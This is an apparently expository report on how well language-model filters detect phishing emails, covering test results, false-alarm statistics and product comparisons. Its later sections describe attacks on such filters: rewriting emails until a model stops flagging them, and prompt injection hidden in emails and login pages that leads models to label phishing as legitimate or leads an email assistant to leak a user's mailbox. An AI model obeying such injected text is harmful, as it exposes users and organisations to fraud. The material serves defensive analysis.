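| Written by human experts | 9 | 100% | 55% |
| Everyday phishing from online collections | 53 | 81% | 69% |

Claude detected 353 of the 363 phishing emails (97.25%). The ten it missed were all everyday phishing, which the researchers had expected to be the easiest to detect. GPT-4o detected only about a quarter of the phishing emails, although both models were among the best available at the time.

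The 97.25% detection rate is hard to generalise from. The researchers' own tool wrote 301 of the 363 phishing emails, so Claude may have been good at recognising the style of one tool. Claude also often gave the sender's address as a reason for suspicion, a clue that is missing when an attacker writes from a real colleague's account. The absence of false alarms is even weaker evidence, because the test included only 18 legitimate emails. An actual false-alarm rate of up to about 15% would be compatible with that result at 95% confidence.

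The wording of a model's instructions can matter even more than the choice of model. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested 11 models with 10 sets of instructions on 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails, all AI-generated. GPT-4o-mini missed less than 1% of the phishing emails when the instructions put security first, but 97% when they emphasised efficiency. Companies that use a general email assistant to spot phishing could therefore get very poor protection even from a capable model.

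Litvak's best instructions, which had the model compare the sender's domain with the link's domain, achieved a detection rate of 93.7% and a false-alarm rate of 3.8%. This worked well partly because the two domains matched in 98.4% of the legitimate test emails. But real companies often link to outside services for documents and meetings, and false alarms rose sharply when Litvak tested emails of that kind. More specific instructions also lowered the detection rate of some already capable models by as much as 19 percentage points, apparently because the models stopped considering other clues.

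A recent test shows how much a model depends on the information it receives. *JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and Khalid, November 2026) compared three low-cost language models with Jev 1.13, a model that returns a decision and a confidence level but no text. The test used 740 phishing and 760 legitimate emails. Each model received only the sender, the subject and a few facts such as the length and the number of spelling mistakes, not the message itself. Jev performed best and caught 98% of the phishing emails, but it also flagged about 290 (38%) of the legitimate ones. Much of a language model's value lies in interpreting the request in an email, which this test left out.

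These tests show that high detection rates are achievable, and that the false-alarm rate varies greatly with the instructions given to the model and the emails used. The results may understate what is possible, because the tests either predate the strongest models of late 2026 or left them out.

### Results from products in use

Products combine all these methods, so tests of whole products better reflect the protection a customer would get. Since July 2025, Microsoft has published comparisons of its own filter, Defender, with other companies' products, using threat data from real customers. Some of these customers rely on Defender alone, some have another company's gateway that filters mail before Defender, and others have an add-on that checks mail after it.

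Microsoft (2026) reported in June that Defender had missed 59% fewer high-severity threats per 1,000 users than the best competing gateway between February and April. Add-ons increased the number of malicious emails caught by an average of 0.13%, or about 13 for every 10,000. The improvement for promotional email was about 17%. Defender made 96% of the removals of malicious emails that had reached the inbox, up from 71% the quarter before.

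Microsoft gains if customers decide they do not need another product, and its method favours that conclusion. The count leaves out phishing emails that no product recognises. The average does not show whether the add-ons caught crude emails or carefully targeted frauds. The share of removals also depends partly on speed, since an add-on cannot remove an email that Defender has already removed.

Check Point, a security company that sells a competing product, makes a more specific objection in *Prevention Before the Inbox*. It says Microsoft counts an add-on's catch only when the add-on moves a message that has already arrived. Check Point's product holds most malicious messages before delivery, so Microsoft did not count those catches. If this description is right, Microsoft's figures badly understate what the product does. Like Microsoft, Check Point also chose a measure on which it came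 first, a December 2025 assessment by the research firm Gartner that ranked it first of 14 vendors for core email protection, with Defender tied for eighth.

Virus Bulletin, which has no filter of its own to promote, ran its May 2026 test for 16 days. It sent the filters 97,781 spam emails, 11,004 of which linked to phishing or malware sites, and 1,177 legitimate emails. Nine of the ten commercial filters caught between 99.5% and 99.99% of the phishing emails without flagging any legitimate ones. The tenth caught 94.1% and had two false alarms. The free filter Rspamd caught only 54.8%, with a false-alarm rate of 3.3%, so the high scores are not simply the result of an easy test.

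However, vendors decide whether Virus Bulletin may publish their results, and half of the products took part privately, so the published scores are probably better than average. The spam also came from three services that collect it in bulk, which are unlikely to receive many emails written for a particular person. In the Braunschweig experiment, the university filter let almost all such emails through.

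Even a bulk campaign can get through filters if it uses a trusted service. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2025) reports that in August 2025 most products in an earlier Virus Bulletin test missed a campaign sent through Google Classroom. The emails came from Google's real address and asked recipients to send an offer to a WhatsApp number. A person might have wondered why a school service was inviting them to discuss bulk orders, and a language model could use the same clue, although the test does not show which products had a language model.

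None of these product tests separates the contribution of AI from that of sender checks and lists of known links. Microsoft says that analysts identify 6.5 times as many malicious alerts and reach verdicts that are 77% more accurate when they use a language-model agent that sorts the emails employees report as suspicious. Microsoft does not give the starting accuracy or the number of analysts, so the size of the benefit is difficult to judge. The agent also handles only reported emails, which is a far easier workload than checking every message that arrives.

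### What the provider can see

The strongest argument for AI-based filtering depends as much on the defender's information as on the quality of the models. A large email provider handles billions of messages and can compare attacks across many mailboxes. In Proofpoint's example, each estate agent saw one ordinary enquiry, but a provider that saw all the enquiries could notice that more than 30 strangers with different stories had made the same request. A model that can recognise what the messages have in common can detect this pattern even when the wording varies.

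The provider also has years of correspondence for many of its users, while an outside attacker has to guess most of it from public sources. An attacker who has broken into a mailbox can read that history too, but usually only for one account at a time.

An email provider can remove all remaining copies of a message after delivery if the first few recipients report it or its link later turns out to be malicious. This helps most against large campaigns and with people who read their email late. It doesn't help someone who has already entered a password, and a unique email sent to one person may never be reported by anyone else.

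Cost used to be a strong reason not to have a language model read every email. At the $3 to $9 per 1,000 emails that Heiding and colleagues estimated, reading every email for an employee who receives 100 a day would cost between $110 and $330 a year. If cheaper checks handled 95% of the emails and the model read only the doubtful 5%, the cost would fall to between about $5.50 and $16. In the November 2026 test, Jev cost 1.5 cents per 1,000 decisions, or 55 cents for the whole year, although it processed only short descriptions of the emails. Providers can therefore afford at least a brief AI check of every message, and a more careful one when the first result is unclear.

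The provider still sees only email. It may know that a supplier has used the same bank account for six years, but it cannot tell whether the supplier has really changed banks.

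## What test accuracy means in a real inbox

Researchers usually test phishing filters on collections in which at least half the emails are attacks. Attacks are much rarer in an ordinary inbox, so a larger share of the filter's alarms will be false. With Litvak's best instructions, for example, the filter caught 93.7% of phishing emails and wrongly flagged 3.8% of legitimate ones. The test used equal numbers of each, so 96% of the flagged emails were phishing. If only one email in 1,000 were phishing, the same rates would mean that only 2.4% of flagged emails were phishing.

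### How many alarms are correct

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives the chance that a flagged message really is an attack. Call the base rate *b*, the detection rate *d* and the false-alarm rate *f*. Attacks that the filter flags make up a share *b* × *d* of all messages, and legitimate messages that it flags make up (1 − *b*) × *f*. Every flagged message belongs to one of these two groups, so:

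Share of flags that are correct = (*b* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose that a filter checks one million messages, of which 1,000 are phishing, and detects 97.25% of the phishing. That was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate in the 381-email test by Heiding and colleagues. The filter catches about 972 phishing emails and misses about 28. The rest depends on its false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct | One false alarm for someone receiving 100 emails a day |
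|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 9% | Every day |
| 0.1% | 999 | 49% | Every 10 days |
| 0.01% | 100 | 91% | Every 100 days |

Better detection hardly changes these shares. With a 1% false-alarm rate, even perfect detection would raise the share of correct flags only from 8.9% to 9.1%. But it would stop the 28 phishing emails that got through, any one of which could be expensive.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applies this reasoning to software that searches records of computer activity for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of ignoring how rare something is when interpreting a test for it. Axelsson's first example is a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

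Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that produced a million activity records a day, 20 of them from break-ins. Even with perfect detection, the false-alarm rate had to be one in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be correct. At one in 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms were correct. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limited the software's usefulness.

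Email is a somewhat easier case because phishing is more common than break-ins were in that example. If 1% of messages were phishing, about half the messages flagged by a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate would be phishing. The share of messages that are phishing also changes over time. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports a sharp rise in email phishing at the end of the July to September quarter. A rise like that makes a filter's alarms more reliable even if the filter stays the same.

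A provider can also raise the base rate by running the language model only on doubtful messages. Suppose faster checks clear 95% of the million messages and leave 50,000 doubtful ones, which include 900 of the 1,000 phishing emails. With a detection rate of 97.25% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the model would catch about 875 of the 900 and raise 491 false alarms, so 64% of its flags would be correct. But the other 100 phishing emails would never reach the model. Its false-alarm rate would probably also exceed 1%, since the legitimate emails it checks are the ones that already looked suspicious.

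### What zero false alarms can prove

A filter that never raised a false alarm would always be right when it flagged a message. Claude raised none in the 381-email test, but only 18 of those emails were legitimate, so there were few chances for a false alarm.

If the true false-alarm rate is *f*, the chance of no false alarms among *n* legitimate emails is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the exact formula, which with 95% confidence is:

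Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

A simpler version, the rule of three, puts the limit at about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. With only 18 emails, the rule gives 17% and the exact formula gives 15%.

A false-alarm rate of 15% would produce about 150,000 false alarms among the million messages, and only about 0.6% of the flags would be correct. Claude's true rate may be far lower, but the test is too small to distinguish an excellent filter from an unusable one.

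Even one false positive in a large test can greatly change how often a positive result is correct. *The First Positive* (2022) considers a test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the false positive rate rises from zero to one in 13,000, the share of positive results that are correct falls from 100% to 4.9%.

A test needs about 3,000 legitimate emails with no false alarms to show that a filter's false-alarm rate is probably below 0.1%, and about 30,000 to show that it is probably below 0.01%. Virus Bulletin's May 2026 test used 1,177 legitimate emails, so the nine commercial filters with no false alarms probably have rates below about 0.25%. At that upper limit, with one phishing email in 1,000 and a detection rate of 99.5%, only about 28% of flagged emails would be phishing. The filters may well be much better, but the test had too few legitimate emails to show it.

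The emails must also resemble those the filter will receive in use. Heiding and colleagues took their 18 emails from their own inboxes, and academics' mail may contain few of the invoices and payment reminders a finance department receives every day. Collecting thousands of genuine business emails is difficult because they are private.

Claude's suspicion scores are more encouraging. On a scale from 0 to 100, it gave legitimate emails an average of 15 and each type of phishing an average between 76 and 84. The researchers note that raising their threshold from 50 to 70 would reduce false alarms but miss more sophisticated attacks. The wide gap between the averages suggests there is room to raise the threshold. Still, an average over 18 emails gives little information about the one unusual email in 1,000 that would cause a false alarm.

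### First messages with almost nothing to judge

In business email compromise, the first email often contains no request. Microsoft reports that between April and June 2026, generic openers such as "Are you at your desk?" made up 87% to 92% of first messages each month, while explicit requests for a payment or document made up 3% to 8%. In the previous quarter, generic openers made up 82% to 84%, according to SC Media.

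Microsoft attributes April's unusually high total of nearly 9 million of these attacks to a few very large campaigns. Those campaigns alone do not explain why generic openers dominate, because the openers were just as dominant in May and June, when the monthly totals fell to 3.4 and 3.9 million. Microsoft's explanation is that attackers prefer to build rapport before asking for anything. Opening with a generic message also keeps the most incriminating part of the fraud out of the first email.

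A more capable language model cannot solve this problem from the text alone, because a real manager might send exactly the same words. Business email compromise is also rare, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Microsoft detected about 16 million of these attacks in the quarter and about 7.6 billion email phishing threats, or roughly one attack for every 470 threats. If one message in 1,000 is phishing, only about two in a million are business email compromise. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, a filter that looked only for these attacks would raise about 100 false alarms for every two attacks it caught.

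A campaign on 1 June 2026 shows how few technical clues such emails can contain. In under three hours, the attacker reached more than 67,000 users at over 42,000 organisations, almost all in the United States. The first wave impersonated sales executives and asked for customers' contact details and an aging report, which lists unpaid customer invoices. A fraudster with both can ask those customers to pay into a new account. The second wave impersonated chief executives or company presidents and asked for their salaries to go to a different bank account.

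The emails had no malicious link or attachment. They passed the sender checks because the attacker had set up a Slovak domain correctly and sent them through Amazon's email service. Those checks verify only the domain, not the person named as the sender. Replies went to mailboxes at domains that resembled those of well-known email providers.

The attacker emailed shared mailboxes such as "payroll" and "accountsreceivable", so there was no need to research individual employees. A script filled in the details of each email, and an invisible image let the attacker see who had opened it and decide whom to pursue. Microsoft attributes the scale of the campaign to this automation and does not mention a language model.

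These emails contained more suspicious detail for a filter to detect than a message such as "Are you at your desk?" does. A language model could detect that a company president was requesting a payroll change from an unfamiliar Slovak address. The campaign is therefore strong evidence against relying on checks of links, attachments and senders, but weaker evidence against filters that interpret the request.

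### Warnings, context and later messages

A false alarm costs less if the filter only adds a warning instead of blocking the message. Heiding and colleagues' economic estimates give a rough idea of how cheap it needs to be. In their example with a medium conversion rate, an automated spear-phishing email earns the attacker $1.72 on average. If each correct flag prevents a loss of that size, the filter breaks even at these costs:

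| False-alarm rate | False alarms per correct flag | Break-even cost of a false alarm | Equivalent time at the average US wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.3 | $0.17 | 17 seconds |
| 0.1% | 1.0 | $1.67 | 3 minutes |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | $16.74 | 29 minutes |

Reading a warning takes a few seconds, so even a false-alarm rate of 1% might be acceptable. Blocking is harder to justify at that rate, because someone has to notice that a purchase order is missing and ask an administrator to release it. With a click rate of 10%, as in Braunschweig, the break-even costs would be less than a fifth as high.

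This calculation assumes that people heed the warnings. Axelsson cites studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships which suggest that most would stop trusting an alarm by the time half its alerts were false. Office workers may react differently, but they are likely to stop noticing a warning that is wrong ten times out of eleven. A filter would do better to warn only when the recipient is about to do something risky, such as changing bank details.

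*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers a similar choice in computer networks. Acting on every alarm is too expensive when attackers are rare, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies for responding to alarms. An email filter could similarly deliver "Are you at your desk?" without a warning, then alert the recipient if the sender later asks for gift cards.

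By then the filter has more evidence. If two messages in a million are business email compromise, clues must multiply the odds of fraud by about 500,000 before fraud is as likely as not. In the invented invoice example, new bank details multiplied the odds by 160, so other clues would have to multiply them by about another 3,000. Those clues could include an executive's name on an address the executive has never used, or a reply address at a different domain. The provider's ability to see mail across many organisations would also have helped with the June campaign, which reached fewer than two users per organisation on average.

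The filter could also check outgoing mail and warn an employee who is about to send an aging report to an unfamiliar domain. This check has to work the first time, because a single reply can give the attacker everything they wanted. The payroll fraud leaves more time, because the money moves only on the next payday. Heiding and colleagues found that language models often gave good advice on suspicious emails, such as verifying the request through another channel. That advice is useful even when the model's verdict is uncertain, because a genuine sender can confirm the request.

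To judge a conversation, however, the filter needs a record of the messages people really exchanged. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) describes an August campaign of more than a million emails that asked accounts departments for payments of nearly $50,000. Each email included a fabricated thread in which the chief executive appeared to forward invoices from the software company ServiceNow. The thread would look consistent to a language model that read only the email, but a provider that hosts the chief executive's mailbox could check whether the earlier messages existed.

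## How attackers use the same models against the filters

Because attackers have the same models as defenders, they can ask a model what gave a phishing email away, then rewrite the email and repeat until the model no longer flags it. Unlike older filters, language models may also follow instructions that an attacker puts in the message. Success rates in tests from 2025 and 2026 range from zero to 85%. How useful these methods are to a real attacker depends on how much the attacker can find out about the filter and how much of the attack a rewrite can change.

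### Rewriting an email until it passes

A 2018 experiment called DeepPhish showed how much an attacker can gain by learning from past results. Alejandro Correa, then chief data scientist at Cyxtera, divided a team into attackers and defenders. According to SecurityWeek's *DeepPhish Project Shows Malicious AI is Not as Dangerous as Feared*, the attackers trained a model on web addresses that a criminal gang had used for phishing, to learn what made an attack succeed. Using the model raised the gang's success rate against existing defences from 0.69% to 20.9%, and a second gang's from 4.9% to 36.28%. The defenders then retrained their own model to take account of these attacks, and the success rate fell again, although SecurityWeek doesn't give a figure for the fall.

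Correa concluded that anti-phishing AI "will always come out on top", but the experiment ended after the defenders' turn, so it could not show how attackers would respond. SecurityWeek concluded that the two sides would keep overtaking each other, which fits the result better. DeepPhish also worked only on web addresses, not on the wording of emails.

SpearBot, a research system from 2024, applied a similar idea to the wording of the email. One language model writes a spear-phishing email, another criticises it, and the first revises it. The critic takes the place of the filter, so the attacker doesn't need access to the real one. Litvak cites SpearBot as evidence that emails written by language models can get past conventional filters and deceive people.

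Some commercial filters let AI-written phishing through even when nobody has rewritten it. *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* (Opara, Modesti and Golightly, 2025) tested Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo on 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4o. According to Teesside University's summary, Gmail let 86% through and Outlook 96%, while Yahoo blocked 90%. Yahoo also marked between 58% and 66% of legitimate AI-written emails as spam, so its high detection rate came partly from blocking the test emails whether or not they were phishing.

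Filters did far better in Virus Bulletin's test, probably because they had already encountered the links and senders of many of its bulk campaigns. The Teesside test used only 63 emails, all from one model, so it cannot reliably rank the three providers. It suggests, however, that these filters have little information for judging an email when the text is new and the sender is unknown.

Opara and colleagues also built a detector, which used 60 measures of writing style, such as the number of commands and the density of clauses. It was 96% accurate on their emails. What appears to be the same detector did far worse in *SoK*, a larger comparison in which Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested five academic detectors and five from industry on public collections of emails. They scored each detector on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Nine of the ten scored lower on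 AI-written text than on human-written text. SecureNet, which scored highest on human-written phishing, dropped from 0.78 to 0.53 on AI-written text.

The AI-written and human-written collections differed in other ways too, so the author may explain only part of that gap. A second comparison avoids the problem, because Chen, Wu and colleagues used the same 1,600 phishing messages each time and changed only the method of rewriting:

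| Detector | Score after replacing words with synonyms | Score after free rewriting by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| PhishingV3 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| ScamLLM | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Writing-style detector | 0.17 | 0.005 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.23 | 0.42 |

The free rewriting method came from *Next-Generation Phishing* (Afane, Wei and colleagues, 2024), which found that it noticeably reduced detection by Gmail, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint. In the later comparison, it weakened most of the better detectors, though SpamAssassin performed better against it than against synonyms. The emails that SecureNet and PhishingV3 missed were less likely to contain open urgency, a mention of logging in or a direct request for information. A rewrite can soften all of these while leading the reader to the same page.

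A softer email may also persuade fewer people. Chen, Wu and colleagues tested the rewritten emails only on detectors, so the number of clicks an attacker might lose is unknown. They also used the released detectors without retraining them or giving them the sender and link information that a working filter would have.

Language models have held up better than these detectors against a single rewrite. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) selected 200 phishing emails that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 had all recognised, had GPT-4o rewrite them in polished business language, and kept the 189 usable results. GPT-4o missed 4.2% of the rewritten emails, Claude missed 12.7%, and Grok missed none. However, Grok also wrongly flagged 24% of legitimate English emails in another part of the study. *Constructing and Benchmarking* (2025)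 reports that a language model tested on original and reworded emails also remained good at detecting phishing, but had trouble telling ordinary spam from legitimate mail.

Writing in another language did not help the attacker in the same way. Hasan and colleagues translated 170 legitimate and nine phishing emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. The models still caught at least eight of the nine phishing emails in every language, but they raised many more false alarms. Claude's average false-alarm rate rose from 2.4% in English to 24.1% in the other three languages, and Grok's rose from 24.1% to 43.3%. Some of the increase may come from the translation, which can make a routine business email read oddly. If emails originally written in those languages cause a similar increase, a company in Dhaka would have to accept far more false alarms than one in London, or set its filter to catch fewer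 phishing emails.

In their conclusion, Hasan and colleagues put the success rate of attacks on the models at 10% to 40%, but the highest rate in their results for phishing that got through is 12.7%. Their rewrites were made in a single attempt, with no feedback from the model they were meant to fool. All three models are now well behind the best available.

### Instructions aimed at the filter

A language model receives both its instructions and the email it has to judge as text, so it may follow anything in the email that looks like an instruction. Exploiting this is called prompt injection. An attacker might add a note to the email telling the AI system that the message is legitimate, or try to make the model answer in a form that the rest of the filter cannot read. A traditional classifier has no equivalent weakness, because it only turns words into a score.

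The person reading the email may never see the added text. Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, call this difference between what people notice and what a model processes "perceptual asymmetry". They tested it on phishing websites, which language models can inspect when an email contains a link. They put attacks into 2,000 imitation login pages and counted an attack as successful if the model did not label the page as phishing. They repeated the test with a defence that marked the page as untrusted material, compared the page's address with a list of genuine ones and checked the format of the model's answer.

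| Model | Attacks that succeeded with minimal instructions | Attacks that succeeded with the defence | Legitimate sites wrongly flagged with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 26.1% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 61.7% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 36.7% | 25.2% |

All four models recognised every one of these pages as phishing before the researchers added the attacks. The most effective attacks presented the page as part of something harmless, such as research or security training. Longer and more detailed instructions to the model were an unreliable defence on their own, cutting the success rate against GPT-5 to 10.1% but raising it against Grok 4 Fast to 76.2%.

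The near-perfect result for GPT-5 did not fully carry over to real phishing sites. When Koide and colleagues added attacks to copies of 25 such sites, 52.0% succeeded against GPT-5 with minimal instructions and 8.9% with the defence. Some of the successful attacks only made the model refuse or give an unreadable answer, and a filter can easily stop these by holding any message for which it gets no valid verdict. An attacker who claims that a page is a training exercise is harder to stop, because some companies do send their staff imitation phishing.

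Hasan and colleagues tried much simpler injections in emails. In one test they added a single instruction to 1,000 ordinary phishing emails. In another they added six different instructions to each of the 189 emails that GPT-4o had rewritten. The table compares the share of phishing that each model missed:

| Model | Rewritten, no instruction | Original, with instruction | Rewritten, with instruction |
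|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| Grok-3 | 0% | 12.3% | 1.6% |

Adding an instruction to a rewritten email made it easier for GPT-4o and Claude to catch. The models probably treated the instruction as a sign of phishing, since an honest supplier has no reason to tell an AI system that an invoice is safe. The 12.3% for Grok may not show much of an effect either. Hasan and colleagues do not report how many of the 1,000 emails each model missed without the instruction, and Grok's overall error rate on the collection from which the emails were drawn was already 12%.

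Injection is therefore a serious problem for a filter that passes a page to a model with a one-line prompt, and a smaller one for a strong model with several protections around it. Injection can also expose the attacker, because a filter can search for text hidden from human readers, and finding some is good evidence against the sender.

An AI assistant that handles someone's email is a more attractive target than a filter. An attacker who gets past a filter has at most delivered a phishing email, which still has to deceive a person. An assistant may be able to read the whole mailbox and send messages. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, gives the example of a malicious email that makes an assistant leak the user's other emails when it summarises the message. This attack can work even if the user never reads the email. Rescorla writes that nobody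 yet knows how to secure such assistants completely, and that current best practice is to assume the model will misbehave and limit the damage it can do. That is a good reason to screen messages before they reach the assistant, using a separate model that cannot send email.

### Rules that an attacker can satisfy

Attackers can also get past a language model without giving it any instructions, if they know what it checks. The best instructions Litvak gave the model relied on comparing the sender's domain with the link's, but an attacker can register a domain for about $10 a year and use it for both.

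Litvak's collection included 73 phishing emails of this kind. With the domain-matching instructions, 11 models caught an average of 84.6% of the other phishing emails but only 43.1% of these. GPT-4o-mini fell from 98.7% to 30.1%. The models were following their instructions. Litvak examined 281 of the longer explanations that models gave for letting such an email through, and in 98% of them the model cited the matching domains as evidence that the email was legitimate. With minimal instructions that did not mention domains, the models caught 81.2% of these emails.

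Litvak then told the models that they could still block an email with matching domains if something else about it looked wrong. This raised GPT-4o-mini's detection rate for the 73 emails to 76.7%, with a false-alarm rate of 8.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 95.9% but wrongly flagged 67.6% of legitimate emails, which would make it useless as a filter. A company that reused one model's instructions with another model could get a very different filter.

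Ten of the emails still got past three of the models. When Litvak ran those ten again, the models missed nine, nine and seven of them. These were deliberately the hardest cases, so the results are weak evidence about phishing in general, but the models' explanations show why they failed. GPT-4o-mini described one attacker's domain as "established", although it could not check when the domain was registered. Litvak concludes that better instructions cannot supply missing facts, and that the model needs outside information such as the domain's age. Deployed filters usually have that information already.

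GPT-4o-mini's 97% miss rate under efficiency instructions was extreme. Across all 11 models, the average miss rate under such instructions was 55%. Under instructions that put security first, the models missed 7% of the phishing but blocked 57% of legitimate emails.

### What an attacker can learn about the filter

An attacker who rewrites an email until it passes the filter needs a way to tell whether it has passed. If each rewrite has the same independent chance *p* of getting through, the attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average. Each attempt should cost no more than three cents, the cost of a complete automated email in Braunschweig, because that price included research on the recipient.

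| Share of rewrites that pass | Average attempts needed | Cost at 3 cents each |
|---|---|---|
| 12.7% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 8 | $0.24 |
| 4.2% (GPT-4o) | 24 | $0.71 |
| 1% | 100 | $3 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $30 |

In the earlier example based on the volunteers, a spear-phishing email brought in $1.72 on average. At that return, searching for a working rewrite for each recipient would become unprofitable once fewer than about 1.7% of rewrites passed the filter. With Braunschweig's lower click rate, the limit would be about 9%. A filter that misses one email in 25 therefore offers little protection against an attacker who can keep trying, while one that misses one in 1,000 could make individual rewriting unprofitable. Attackers can spread the cost by reusing wording that works, and a fraudster hoping for a million-dollar transfer would willingly pay $30 to get an email through.

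The calculation assumes that attackers learn the result of each attempt, which they sometimes can. Anyone can open an account with a free email service, send messages to it and see which ones reach the inbox, much as malware authors test their programs against antivirus software. The payroll fraudsters of June 2026 used an invisible image to learn who had opened their emails, and therefore which emails had arrived. But a new test account has no colleagues, suppliers or past invoices, so a message that passes there may be caught in the mailbox of an accountant who has dealt with the real supplier for years. The provider can also see the test messages, and a stream of near-identical emails to a new account is suspicious.

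An attacker who cannot test on the real filter can practise on a privately run model, as SpearBot's writer did with its critic. Whether an email that passes the private model also passes the real filter depends on how similar the two are. Chen, Wu and colleagues found that SecureNet caught only 7.4% of a set of phishing emails written by a DeepSeek model, while the writing-style detector caught 87.8%. The two had almost identical overall scores on that set, so the writing-style detector probably raised many more false alarms. Still, an email tuned to pass one could easily fail the other. Practising privately should work best against a company that uses a well-known model with standard instructions and little else.

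Rewriting a phishing email does not give a stranger a history of correspondence with the recipient. Even an attacker who has broken into a supplier's mailbox still has to give a new bank account to divert a payment. A filter that focuses on the request is therefore harder to evade by rewriting than one that focuses on style.

Changing the rest of the attack takes more work than changing the wording. If a provider has linked a domain, login page or bank account to earlier fraud, rewording the email will not help, and the attacker has to replace whatever was linked. The attackers who sent campaigns through Google Classroom and Jira did not need a new domain, but they had less control over how the email looked and where it came from.

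Attackers choose when to send and can finish testing beforehand, so they usually make the last move when they send one email to one accountant. In a large campaign, the provider can make the last move by removing copies that are still unread.

### When both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examined what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more in cybersecurity. As Murphy and Stone (2025) summarise the result in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, an increase tends to help the attacker when total investment is low and the defender when it is high.

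The reason is easiest to see with software flaws. An attacker can use any flaw that the defender has not yet found and fixed. If a program has *N* flaws, the attacker finds a share *a* of them and the defender independently finds a share *d*, then:

Flaws the attacker can use = *N* × *a* × (1 − *d*)

If a program has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find 10% of them, the attacker can use nine that the defender missed. If each finds 50%, that number rises to 25, but at 90% it falls back to nine, and at 99% only about one remains. The defender wins in the end because the number of flaws is limited. Murphy and Stone point out that real systems keep changing, so new flaws appear while defenders are fixing the old ones.

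Phishing fits this theory only in part. A deceptive email can be worded in endless ways, so a filter that learns particular wordings will always have new ones to learn. But a fraudster can usefully ask for far fewer things, mainly a payment, a login, a file or information. More investment should therefore favour the defender if it goes into recognising and checking those requests. Chen, Wu and colleagues reach a similar view from their tests, and recommend that detectors model what an email is meant to get the reader to do. The weakness of this approach is that many such requests are legitimate.

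*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours the attacker and nine that it favours the defender, considers how AI might change each, and concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer. Several of the arguments apply directly to email. In the attacker's favour, one success is enough, the attacker chooses the target and the time, and the defender's systems have to be reliable. The sender loses almost nothing when a phishing email fails, whereas blocking a real invoice causes trouble for the filter's owner. In the defender's favour, an attacker has to get through every layer of protection, and defenders can observe their own networks. AI can strengthen that last advantage considerably, because a provider already holds far more mail than people could read.

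Lohn also separates the question of who has the advantage today from which way AI will shift it. Attackers could keep the advantage in phishing even if AI-based filters reduced their success, and the filters would still be worth having.

All of this assumes that defenders invest. Murphy and Stone argue that many companies don't, and call them "trailing-edge organizations". They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had trained staff in cybersecurity in the past year. Such a company may have been safe because attacking it was not worth a skilled criminal's time. Once AI reduces the work each attack takes, that protection disappears. Murphy and Stone expect many of these companies to spend more only after an attack has hurt them.

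Spear phishing has become cheaper in this way, but late adopters are less of a problem for email filtering than for most other defences. When a large email provider improves its filter, a five-person plumbing firm gets the improvement without doing anything. The firm still has to turn on two-factor authentication itself and make sure its bookkeeper rings suppliers before changing their bank details. Companies that run their own mail servers, or pay for a separate filter and rarely update it, remain exposed in the way Murphy and Stone describe.

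### Access to models and defence downstream

One response to the equal-access objection is to restrict attackers' access to the models. Rescorla describes safeguards such as refusals as modestly effective for models that a company hosts itself, though attackers and developers continually adapt to each other. These safeguards don't stop an attacker who runs an open model privately. The best open models have historically been six months to a year behind the best closed ones, but Rescorla notes that recent Chinese models are competitive on some tasks.

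Developers could also give defenders a new model before releasing it to everyone. Lohn considers three situations, in which developers fully control access to a capability, control it partly, or have lost control because models have spread. Early access helps most when defenders can use the time to make a lasting repair. For example, a software company that finds a flaw before attackers do can remove it permanently. An email provider, by contrast, can judge suspicious messages better for a few months, after which attackers can test their messages against a comparable model.

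Even so, the head start may help filters more than phishers. The Braunschweig experiment showed that attackers can write a convincing invitation without the newest model, but a filter may need that model to detect anything odd in it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the main defences against misuse have to be downstream of the model, at the places where attackers use its output. In one of their examples, phishing, an attacker may ask for a summary of someone's public posts and then for a persuasive email. Neither request is harmful by itself, and the same email could be marketing. The attacker's plan makes the combination harmful, and the model has no access to that plan. A model that refused everything a phisher might ask for would be useless to many honest people.

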